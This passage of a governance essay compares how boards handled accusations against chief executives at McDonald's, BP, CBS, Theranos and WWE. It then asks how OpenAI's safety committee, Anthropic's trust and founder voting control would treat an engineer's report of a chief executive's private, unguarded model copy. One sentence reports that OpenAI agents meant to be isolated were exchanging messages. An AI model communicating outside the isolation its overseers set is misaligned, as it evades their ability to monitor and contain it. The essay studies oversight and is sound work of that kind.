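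McDonald's could reopen the matter only because of the wording of its contracts. In the separation agreement, Easterbrook gave up his claims against the company, but the company did not give up its claims against him. The severance plan also let it reclaim payments if it found "at any time" that he had given cause for dismissal. Spector and colleagues recommend that boards re-examine their definitions of "cause". A lab could define cause in its chief executive's contract to include private use of unreleased models and misleading the directors about safety. Otherwise the directors in the engineer's case might not know whether they could withhold a payoff, even if they were sure that the chief executive should go.

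### BP

In May 2022, BP's board received allegations about chief executive Bernard Looney's personal relationships with colleagues, reportedly from an anonymous source (City A.M., *Disgraced BP chief Looney misses out on £32m pay package*). The board reviewed them with help from outside lawyers and found no breach of the company's code of conduct. In July, Looney gave the directors assurances about his past and future behaviour, and the board took no further action and did not make the matter public.

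Similar allegations arrived in 2023. Today in the Markets, citing the Financial Times, said they included a claim that Looney had promoted women with whom he had had undisclosed relationships. If the claim was true, he had used company jobs to favour people close to him, so the matter went beyond his private life. He resigned on September 12, accepting that he had not been "fully transparent" the year before.

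In December the board concluded that he had "knowingly misled" it in July 2022 and dismissed him immediately, ending his notice period early. He lost £32.4 million in pay. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that 87 percent of this followed from his resignation, 10 percent from the dismissal for misconduct and 3 percent from a discretionary clawback. The board's finding therefore cost him only about £3 million. Most of the rest was unvested share awards.

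*BP Focuses on Misleading Statements, Not Relationships* (Newman, 2023) points out that BP's statement concentrated on the false assurances. This was convenient for the directors because they didn't have to establish which relationships had broken which rule. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman two months after Looney resigned, they gave a similar reason, but in general terms and without an example. BP's directors could point to what their chief executive had told them in a particular month, which he had conceded was incomplete.

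So a board has good reason to ask an accused chief executive for a specific, signed answer. Once the directors in the engineer's case had secured the server records, they could ask whether anyone had copied an unreleased model for the chief executive outside the normal process. BP seems to have made the mistake of treating the answer as the end of the inquiry, though it has not published enough about the 2022 review to be sure.

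### CBS

In November 2017 a woman told police in Hollywood that Leslie Moonves, the chairman and chief executive of CBS, had sexually assaulted her in the 1980s. Prosecutors said a police captain who had worked for years as Moonves's private bodyguard leaked her confidential report to him (Fortune, 2022). New York's attorney general found that CBS executives then worked with the captain to keep the complaint out of the press (Constantine Cannon, 2022).

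The attorney general alleged that CBS and its "senior leadership" knew of multiple allegations and intentionally concealed them for months. Pallotta's *Les Moonves, CBS to pay $30 million in settlement with NY AG* reports that another senior executive who knew of the allegations sold millions of dollars of CBS shares before the allegations became public. The term "senior leadership" does not make clear how much the independent directors knew.

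The CBS board's actions are clearer from July 2018, when The New Yorker published accusations from six women against Leslie Moonves, the chief executive. The board hired two law firms to investigate but kept Moonves in his job while they worked. The directors had other reasons to keep him, since they had sided with him that spring in a lawsuit against the company's controlling stockholder. He left on September 9, the day the magazine published accusations from six more women, and in December the board refused him $120 million in severance. Moonves has denied any non-consensual sex.

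CBS and Moonves settled with the attorney general in November 2022 for $30.5 million. CBS paid $22 million of that to shareholders and $6 million to programmes against harassment and assault, and Moonves paid $2.5 million (Calvan, 2022, *CBS and its former chief to pay $30.5 million*). CBS also had to overhaul how it handles reports of harassment.

An accuser who avoids the company's channels can still end up informing the accused first. William Saunders proposed sending reports from lab staff to an outsider as well as the board. His proposal therefore works only if the outsider isn't a friend of the chief executive, but the officials and experts who understand frontier AI often know the people who run the labs.

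### The four cases compared

| | Theranos | McDonald's | BP | CBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser | General counsel and head of sales | Undisclosed in 2019; anonymous in 2020 | Reportedly anonymous in 2022; undisclosed in 2023 | A woman who went to the police; later, twelve women in a magazine |
| Route | Straight to directors | To the company, then the independent directors | To the board | Police, then a leak to the accused; later the press |
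| First response | Decided to remove Holmes, then kept her | Dismissed Easterbrook with severance after a narrow search | Accepted Looney's assurances | Executives hid the complaint; after the first article, directors began an inquiry but kept Moonves |
| What changed the board's mind | Holmes's promises | Emails on the company's servers | New allegations and Looney's admission | More accusers in the press |
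| Time taken | Directors never removed her over the 2008 warning; press exposure took about seven years | 16 days to dismissal, about nine months to the fuller facts | 16 months | Ten months from the police complaint |
| Main cost | Over $700 million from investors; unreliable test results for patients | Over $40 million in severance, later recovered through a lawsuit | £32.4 million, borne by Looney | $30.5 million, of which Moonves paid $2.5 million |

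Of the six main decisions about whether to remove a sitting chief executive, three left the accused in office (Theranos in 2008, BP in 2022 and CBS after the first article) and three ended with the chief executive's departure (McDonald's in 2019, BP in 2023 and CBS after the second article). BP and CBS are the most useful comparisons because each board changed its decision about the same person within a short time.

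At both companies, new accusations came just before the change. Further reports also prompted the second inquiry at Nestlé. A second accuser makes it harder to dismiss a complaint as a grudge or a misunderstanding. But Theranos's directors had two accusers at once and still backed down, and McDonald's needed only one allegation in 2019 because Easterbrook admitted it.

Boards may give too much weight to what a chief executive admits. McDonald's directors acted in 2019 on almost exactly what Easterbrook had conceded. BP's first review ended with assurances from Looney, who left once he accepted that they had been incomplete. A chief executive who admits something minor early on can make directors think they know the full story. In the engineer's case, the chief executive might admit to skipping a form when ordering the copy.

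Documents had a limited effect on how these boards dealt with their chief executives. The photographs proved what Easterbrook had done and allowed the company to recover its money, but he had already lost his job. Esquivel's evidence persuaded the Theranos directors that the forecasts were false, but it could not settle what they should do about a founder who was sorry.

Press attention seems to have been decisive at CBS, whose board was close to its chief executive, Les Moonves. The attorney general's settlement with CBS came four years after he left, so it can't explain his departure. The McDonald's board acted without press attention. Reporters eventually stopped Theranos by damaging its business, but they didn't persuade its directors to act.

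McDonald's and BP had chairs who were independent of management. Moonves chaired the CBS board himself, and Lucas, who chaired Theranos's, had invested in the company and had eased out a sceptical director on Holmes's behalf. This fits the idea that an independent chair helps. But it can't explain why BP's board decided differently in 2022 and 2023, because Helge Lund chaired it both times.

Having a replacement ready best fits the pattern of which boards removed their chief executive. McDonald's promoted the head of its American business on the day it announced Easterbrook's departure, and according to the company's complaint, the share price had fully recovered by mid-December. BP turned to its finance chief and CBS to its chief operating officer. Theranos's candidate was a reluctant retiree, and OpenAI's directors had an interim chief executive who wanted her predecessor back. BP's finance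 chief was also available in 2022, when the board did nothing, so having a successor probably makes removal possible without making it likely. A lab's independent directors could still easily prepare by agreeing every year on who would take over in an emergency and asking that person whether they would do it.

None of this amounts to a statistical test. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and six decisions can't separate them.

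### Cases that never became public

These companies are also a badly skewed sample, because their cases became known through lawsuits and books. Some boards must have confirmed an accusation, negotiated a quiet exit and announced that the chief executive was leaving for personal reasons. Others have presumably closed true reports that never became public.

The public did not learn of BP's 2022 review until the 2023 allegations. If nobody had complained again, the review might have stayed unknown, and the first accusation would be missing from comparisons like this one. The pattern of directors dismissing a first report and believing a second is therefore partly a result of how cases become public. Press attention probably looks more important than it is for the same reason.

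McDonald's board looked exemplary for eight months after it dismissed Easterbrook, until the anonymous report arrived. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, had said that the dismissal "sent a profound message throughout the company". Some other boards now admired for acting firmly may also have found only what the chief executive was willing to admit.

These cases are decent evidence of how a board can fail, though they can't show how often boards do. For example, a search limited to one phone misses what is on the server, no matter how many other companies searched properly.

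### Accusations that directors can understand

Three of these four cases, like the one at Wynn Resorts, concern sex or relationships, which directors can judge without an expert. McDonald's banned relationships between employees and the people they managed, and a dated photograph was close to conclusive. Even so, two of the three boards at first left the chief executive in place, and the third let him go with his severance.

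The accusations at Theranos were closer to what an AI lab's directors might face, because judging them required knowing what a machine could do. In 2008 the board had some technical ability, since it included Channing Robertson, an associate dean of engineering at Stanford. The later board had two former secretaries of state and several retired senators and military officers, who would have struggled to judge whether a blood analyser worked. George Shultz had to decide whether to believe his grandson, who had worked with the devices, or a chief executive he admired, and he had no independent expert to ask.

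A director who read the engineer's report would be in much the same position. The chief executive could call the copy a routine test version and the missing logs an oversight. Most directors couldn't tell whether that explanation fit this particular copy. They would also find the report less shocking than a photograph.

Delay would probably also do more harm at an AI lab. The 16 months between the first allegation and Looney's departure were embarrassing for BP, and McDonald's eventually got its money back. If a lab's directors took 16 months to establish that the chief executive had a private, unguarded model, they could dismiss the executive and reclaim the shares, but they might never be certain they had found every copy of the model.

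## Safety committees and trusts as recipients

OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body that might handle a technical accusation against the chief executive better than an ordinary board would. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors. Neither company designed its body to receive complaints about the chief executive. How useful each body would be for that depends on whether staff can reach it without going through management, what the company must tell it, whether it can investigate, and whether it can remove the chief executive or only stop a model's release.

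### OpenAI's safety committee

When OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024), so a complaint to the committee about him would have gone to him. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair.

The committee's formal authority now rests on promises OpenAI made in 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI made these promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities for the public and agreed in return not to oppose the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand precautions,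 up to halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

The committee has used those powers. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. The delays caused by data requests are the more useful precedent for an accusation, because they suggest that the committee can get information by withholding approval until it arrives. Stalling would then delay the release, which a chief executive racing a competitor would want to avoid.

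The committee's formal right to information is narrower than its power over releases. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive whatever the company regularly sends its directors, and any other safety information it shares with them. SB 53 may not entitle him to the quarterly file of staff reports, since he is a director of the nonprofit only, but he should still get it because the company's directors do. However, he learns only what they learn, so executives who kept a bad test result out of the board papers would keep it from him too, without breaking the agreement.

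In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this or other early failures of containment. The public therefore can't judge from this case how well bad news reaches the committee.

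Staff have no guaranteed route to the committee because OpenAI's compliance team decides which safety concerns to escalate to it. The memorandum has no clause on staff reports, and neither does the list of commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An employee could look up Kolter's university address and write to him, but sending details of an unreleased model to an outside mailbox could easily count as mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI gave that reason for dismissing three safety employees in October 2026. The employee's first message should contain no secrets and only ask for a safe way to send them.

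The committee is unusually well equipped to understand any report that reaches it. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now known, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He could judge whether a chief executive's explanation for a model without safeguards made technical sense. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having said this publicly, he has less reason than most directors to dismiss a warning because it would embarrass the company. He also advises a US government AI centre, but he recuses himself there from everything to do with OpenAI,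 so reporting a concern to him does not amount to reporting it to the government.

The committee is less well equipped to investigate. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the foundation employed anybody to help oversee the company. The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But those staff would still work for the accused chief executive. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year on its charitable work, so it could easily afford to hire a few investigators.

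### Two boards with mostly the same members

The committee can stop a release but cannot dismiss the chief executive. The company's board has that power. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. If the foundation thought the directors were protecting the chief executive, it could appoint new ones.

But the two boards have nearly the same members. In June 2026 the foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, Altman included. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance". *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July. Christiano then joined only the foundation's board, and attends the company's meetings as a non-voting observer.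 If nobody has left since, the foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them make up the company's entire board.

OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director, in addition to Kolter, would serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version of the promise, which requires two such directors. California's version refers to a "current" foundation director, and Christiano was not one when OpenAI signed it. A strict reader could argue that OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board, but the practical difference is small, and Christiano is probably a better overseer than a banker moved from that board would be.

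The foundation's two separate directors, Kolter and Christiano, would change the result only if the company's board were one vote short of dismissing the chief executive and both of them supported dismissal. This assumes that everyone attends, each director votes the same way on both boards, and the accused votes to stay. Dismissal takes five of the nine votes on the company's board. If only four directors support it, they fail there, but with Kolter and Christiano they have six of the 11 votes on the foundation's board, enough to replace the company directors who refused. If only three support it, they lose on both boards. Abstentions or special voting rules would alter these numbers, but the foundation would still be a weak check on a board that firmly supports its chief executive.

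Some of the shared directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. This is fairly weak evidence of bias, since a customer can buy AI from another company. The larger problem is that directors who chose to keep a chief executive while acting as the company's board would have to overrule themselves when acting as the foundation's board. OpenAI agreed to train them every year in the difference between their two sets of duties, in a course that the company's own chief compliance officer helps to teach.

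Kolter's committee could investigate Altman discreetly only if it already had authority to investigate executives and hire its own lawyers. Otherwise it would have to ask the foundation's board, and Altman sits on that board too. The published commitments cover the committee's authority over models but don't mention investigations of people.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to make directors answer to somebody other than investors. The trustees hold a special share that has no financial value but lets them elect and remove most of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that this covered four of the seven seats in early October 2026. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the four, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.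 Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the remaining seats, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the third.

The trust itself had a vacancy too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees for its five places:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank;
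- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

When Bernanke joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. This is the trust's best qualification for hearing an accusation against the chief executive, because almost everyone else who might handle one, from the compliance officer to many directors, owns shares that could lose value in a scandal.

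Independence also depends on who picks the trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five, of whom only Shah remains. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when announcing a later appointment. A chief executive whom the trustees consult could steer them towards agreeable people, although consulting the company is reasonable and doesn't give it a veto. Short terms also make it easy for the other trustees to drop one who asks awkward questions. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

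Trustees are entitled to less information than Kolter is. Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the company. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, and both require advance notice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That probably overstates its direct power, since Anthropic's own description mentions only notice. The prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees could try to stop a decision by asking directors to block it and replacing those who refused.

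The trustees also advise Anthropic's leadership on the risks and social effects of AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The 2023 announcement doesn't set a schedule for those conversations. If executives decide when to ask for advice and on what, the trustees could talk with them often about subjects such as economic policy without ever learning of a complaint.

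SB 53 doesn't make up for this, because its quarterly sharing of staff reports covers only officers and directors, and trustees are neither. The directors the trustees elected would receive the reports. Delaware courts have generally let a director share board information with a stockholder when everyone understands that the director represents that stockholder. It is uncertain whether the trust's directors represent it in this way, since they also owe duties to the company and all of its stockholders. A cautious director would ask a lawyer before sharing the reports, but the company's lawyer works for the accused chief executive.

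Employees may have no documented route to the trustees. The 2023 announcement doesn't describe one, and both recipients AIWI found in the December 2025 reporting policy were company founders. One of the channels Anthropic added in February 2026 could lead to the trust, but an employee would need to read the full policy to confirm this.

An employee who wrote directly to Bernanke would also take a legal risk. SB 53 protects reports only to certain recipients, and a trustee without authority over daily management doesn't clearly fit any of them. One protected recipient is a person with authority over the employee, and Kolter has a somewhat better claim to be one because he can require the company to change how it handles a model.

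### Is the trust too weak?

The watchdog site AI Lab Watch made the best-known criticism in a blog post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic disclosed the override from the start. In 2023 it called the trust an experiment and explained that large supermajorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, because a new structure is rarely right the first time. Its outside lawyers defended this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), noting that the required supermajority grows as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust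 is powerless* reports that Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so would not count towards a supermajority.

These are good answers to the fear that big investors would abolish the trust to make more money, but they are much less reassuring when the accused is a founder. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them, so a popular chief executive might survive the trustees' opposition. According to the lawyers' article, the company and large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. An employee whose warning the trustees ignored could not enforce them.

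Secrecy makes the trust's strength hard to assess. In October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, so outsiders couldn't rule out that the trust had promised to elect particular directors. There may be no such promise, but an employee deciding whether to risk her career on the trustees' independence would want to read both documents.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The original trustees included Christiano and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, both of whom had worked on risks from AI, while the present four are mostly known for work in other fields. Experience with AI risk matters a good deal for deciding how dangerous a new model is, but less for judging an accusation against an executive, which is largely about honesty, conflicts of interest and broken rules. A former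 central banker has probably seen more such cases than most AI researchers. The trustees would still need an expert to read the server logs, but they could hire one.

There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's executives. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock market listing to put more pressure on the company's governance. Trustees who moved against a chief executive would now also have to explain their decision to public stockholders as the share price fell.

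### What the other labs have

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no counterpart to the foundation or the trust. At each, the highest internal recipient is the parent company's board or one of its committees. Microsoft's board, for instance, assigns responsible AI to the committee that also handles environmental and social policy. Google DeepMind has an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg, but the council is made up of insiders and does not act as a check on them.

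Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division have an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic because the head of the lab has a boss. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, so the usual channels have a fair chance of working if he is accused. The advantage disappears if the accused is the parent company's own chief executive, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at SpaceX.

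### The engineer's report at OpenAI and Anthropic

Suppose the engineer who found the private, unguarded copy works at OpenAI and manages to get her report to Kolter. He and Christiano would understand it at once. Nobody has proposed to release the copy, so the committee's power to halt releases doesn't directly apply. But the committee also oversees safety and security practices in model development, and an unlogged copy without safeguards surely falls within that role. The committee could demand that the company isolate the copy, restore the logs and hand over the access records.

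The people carrying out those demands would work for the accused, who could delay the work or quietly delete records first. The committee has some leverage in this case because the copy is of OpenAI's newest unreleased model. The company will eventually want approval to launch it, and the committee could refuse until an outside expert had examined the servers. That might take weeks, and someone could move the copy during that time. To suspend the chief executive in the meantime, Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade at least four directors who sit on both boards.

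At Anthropic she would have more trouble getting a hearing but might have a shorter path to getting the chief executive dismissed. Suppose she writes to Shah. The trustees can't order anyone to open the logs, so they would ask the directors they elected to investigate. The trust had elected three of the six directors in office in October. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, as he plainly would here. If he abstained from a vote on his own suspension, the trust's three directors would outvote the other two. If he voted against it, the board would split three to three and the motion would fail.

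The trustees could solve that by filling the vacant seat, which would give their directors four votes out of seven. They wouldn't need the chief executive's agreement, and could perhaps do it within days if they had a candidate ready. The listing may have changed the rule on ties, but the trust's directors are still a majority when every seat is full. Leaving one of their seats empty for months therefore weakens the trust when it might need to act quickly.

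The rule on advance notice could also help her. Copying a model from one company machine to another probably isn't a "transfer" that requires notice to the trustees, but it might be if the chief executive had moved the copy to a private server. An executive acting in secret would be unlikely to notify the trustees, but the missing notice would be useful evidence because they could confirm it themselves, without relying on an expert, a log or the chief executive's word.

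## Founder voting control

If the four directors whom Anthropic's trust elects dismissed the chief executive, the founders couldn't simply vote them out. At most founder-led companies, by contrast, whoever holds most of the votes can respond to a dismissal by replacing the directors with a board that rehires the chief executive. Lawyers call a person or group with that power a controlling stockholder.

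A chief executive who holds a majority of the votes could remove directors within hours of being dismissed by them. Unless a Delaware company's charter forbids it, stockholders can act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. The holders of enough votes sign a document and deliver it to the company, and the other stockholders find out afterwards. Collecting signatures from thousands of scattered investors would take weeks, but a chief executive with a majority needs only their own signature.

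### How a small stake becomes a majority

Founders usually get this power from shares that carry extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 15 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns 85, with one vote each. The founder then has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64 percent, with 15 percent of the stock. In general, a founder who owns a fraction s of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, has this fraction of the votes:

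10s ÷ (1 + 9s)

The founder's share of the votes passes one half once s is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The founder in the example could therefore sell five shares, which would normally convert to one vote each on sale, and still have 53 percent of the votes. The founder would then bear a tenth of any fall in the company's value from a scandal, but could decide alone who sat on the board that investigated it.

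### Anthropic's single share

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, however few ordinary shares they own. They hold these votes through their company, the Founder LLC, which owns one share of Class F stock. Issuing more stock doesn't reduce that percentage. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which together would be roughly a tenth of the company by his other figures. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the stock and still a majority of the general votes.

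The arrangement took effect with the stock market listing, which closed on November 20. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). According to the prospectus, the buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote.

A majority of seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) names them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, were accused, he would need three of the other six to form a majority. Those six include his sister, Daniela, and Kaplan, who was the officer who received anonymous reports under the company's December 2025 policy. If no majority can agree, the LLC must cast the share's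 votes in the same proportions as the public's.

The founders' company can also expel a member for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. A damning investigation might count as cause, depending on how the company's rules define it. Each founder can name successors in a confidential ranking, so staff can't know who would inherit a departing founder's vote.

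The founders control the election of only the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive over a report like the engineer's, the founders couldn't use the Class F share to remove them. But Amodei would still be a director, because a Delaware board can't expel one of its own members and his seat depends on the founders' votes. He would keep receiving board papers unless the other directors moved the matter to a committee without him.

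Anthropic's board has members who would suit such a committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But Daniela Amodei sits on the nominations and governance committee, which Nasdaq allows because Anthropic is a controlled company.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders would need the employees' support as well as their own 50.1 percent to overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops had found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trust without its consent. With the listing, employees received a new class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on "certain limited matters".

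The need for employees' votes is a safeguard against a chief executive whom the staff distrust. But staff may side with a popular chief executive before they know the facts, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees expected a fight, they would need to explain themselves to employees early, which is difficult while an investigation is secret.

The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic's board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. Companies once adopted this structure to slow hostile takeovers. It also protects directors from an angry stockholder, because Delaware law normally lets stockholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause. Anthropic's directors would benefit more from that protection while the founders are still there.

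### Meta, SpaceX, Alphabet and OpenAI

Mark Zuckerberg can replace Meta's whole board by himself. In 2025 he held about 13 percent of the company's stock but about 61 percent of the votes, almost all through ten-vote shares. According to a headline alongside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta has since created a new class of stock, after Zuckerberg told directors he might leave California over a wealth tax, so these percentages may have changed. He wouldn't have to wait for a meeting to replace the board, because the charter Meta adopted for its 2012 listing lets stockholders act by written consent as long as the ten-vote shares hold a majority of the votes.

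Zuckerberg's votes have also protected management from outside warnings. Ya Libnan reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting stockholders who tried to raise such issues at annual meetings. The stockholders could speak at those meetings but could not win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed.

Elon Musk has similar power over xAI through SpaceX, which owns it. In the years before the merger, he held about 42 percent of SpaceX's stock and 79 percent of its votes. The merger and the listing will have changed both figures, but according to the Reuters story that Ya Libnan reprinted, the listing concentrated power with Musk. SpaceX is also incorporated in Texas, which since 2025 has let listed companies require stockholders to own as much as 3 percent of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. At a company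 worth $1 trillion, that could mean owning $30 billion of shares.

At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of the votes in 2025, and both are directors, but Sundar Pichai is chief executive. If an employee accused Pichai, he couldn't protect himself by replacing the board. Page and Brin could replace it to protect him, or they could support it, and neither would be judging an accusation against himself.

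OpenAI's chief executive has no block of votes, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors.

### Vince McMahon's return to WWE

The clearest example of a controlling stockholder undoing a board's work is Vince McMahon, who was also chairman and chief executive of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE). On March 30, 2022, WWE's directors began receiving anonymous emails about him. The writer claimed to be a friend of a former WWE paralegal and alleged that McMahon had doubled her salary after starting a sexual relationship with her. He had agreed to pay her $3 million to keep quiet.

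The directors responded fairly well. In April a committee of independent directors began an investigation with an outside law firm and soon found older agreements with other women. The Wall Street Journal published the story on June 15. Two days later McMahon stepped aside during the inquiry, and his daughter Stephanie took his place. He announced his retirement on July 22. The company later disclosed that it should have recorded $19.6 million of payments by McMahon as its own expenses. The committee finished its investigation that autumn.

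But McMahon had kept his shares, which carried about 81 percent of the votes. In December he told the board he wanted to come back to lead a review of the company's future, including a possible sale. The directors answered unanimously that his return would not be in stockholders' interests. On January 5, 2023, he announced that he had used his votes, by written consent, to replace three directors with himself and two former WWE executives. He also said he wouldn't support a sale or a new broadcasting deal unless he was executive chairman.

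Two more directors resigned, including Man Jit Singh, who had led the investigation. Within days the new board made McMahon executive chairman, and Stephanie McMahon resigned.

WWE's directors received an anonymous accusation against the chief executive, believed it enough to hire lawyers, and saw him leave within four months. Few of the other boards described here did as much, though press coverage surely helped WWE's. The directors couldn't keep him out because he retained voting control throughout the investigation.

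The inquiry still had some effect. McMahon repaid the company about $17 million of its costs, and in January 2025 he settled with the SEC over the undisclosed agreements, paying a $400,000 penalty and reimbursing the company a further $1.33 million. He left for good in January 2024, a day after the former paralegal, Janel Grant, sued him, alleging sexual assault and trafficking, which he denies. By then WWE had merged into a company in which another firm held 51 percent, so he no longer had the votes to return. Her allegations were also much more serious than those of 2022, so it is hard to say how much his loss of control mattered.

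### What directors can do against a controlling stockholder

Directors who investigate a controlling stockholder have to assume that they could lose their seats at any moment, so they have reason to secure evidence and write down findings as they go instead of waiting for a polished report. The next board may gain the right to read the committee's privileged papers but may be slow to act on them. A signed record of the findings at least makes it harder for the new directors to claim that nobody told them.

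A director of a listed company can also make a disagreement public by resigning. If a director leaves over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe it to investors within four business days, and it must publish any letter the director writes about it. A director whom stockholders remove without cause has no such right, so one who expects to be removed by written consent has reason to resign first. But resigning also lets the controlling stockholder fill the seat, which makes it a poor first step. The disclosure rule covers Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, but not OpenAI.

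Reporting to the authorities is often more useful. A director's duty of confidentiality doesn't generally prevent a report of lawbreaking, and a regulator can demand the server logs no matter who sits on the board. In the engineer's case, directors could tell California's attorney general that the chief executive's private copy breached the company's published safety framework. If the copy broke no law and no published promise, the state might have little to investigate.

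Directors can have the company sue the chief executive, but the claim belongs to the company, so a new board could drop it. They can also ask the Delaware Court of Chancery for a quick ruling on whether their removal was valid, but they will usually lose if the controlling stockholder followed the rules.

A more drastic step is to dilute the controlling stockholder. In May 2018 CBS's directors approved a dividend of new voting shares that would have cut the votes of Shari Redstone's family company from about 79 percent to about 17 percent. She had already changed the bylaws by written consent to stop them. The court refused to restrain her while the board met, and the directors gave up the plan in a settlement that September, on the day Leslie Moonves left. Moonves had sided with the directors. A controlling stockholder who isn't the accused can therefore be a check on a chief executive whom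 the board is too fond of. Anthropic's directors couldn't do the same, since nothing they issue dilutes the Class F share.

### Delaware's 2025 changes

Delaware courts had begun to put modest limits on how controlling stockholders use their votes. In a 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, controlling stockholder Eddie Lampert had removed two directors and rewritten the bylaws by written consent to stop the board from liquidating part of the business. Vice Chancellor Laster ruled that a controlling stockholder who uses votes to change the status quo must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. He found that Lampert had met that standard because Lampert sincerely believed the liquidation would destroy value. A chief executive who removed directors to end an investigation of themselves would find it much harder to prove good faith.

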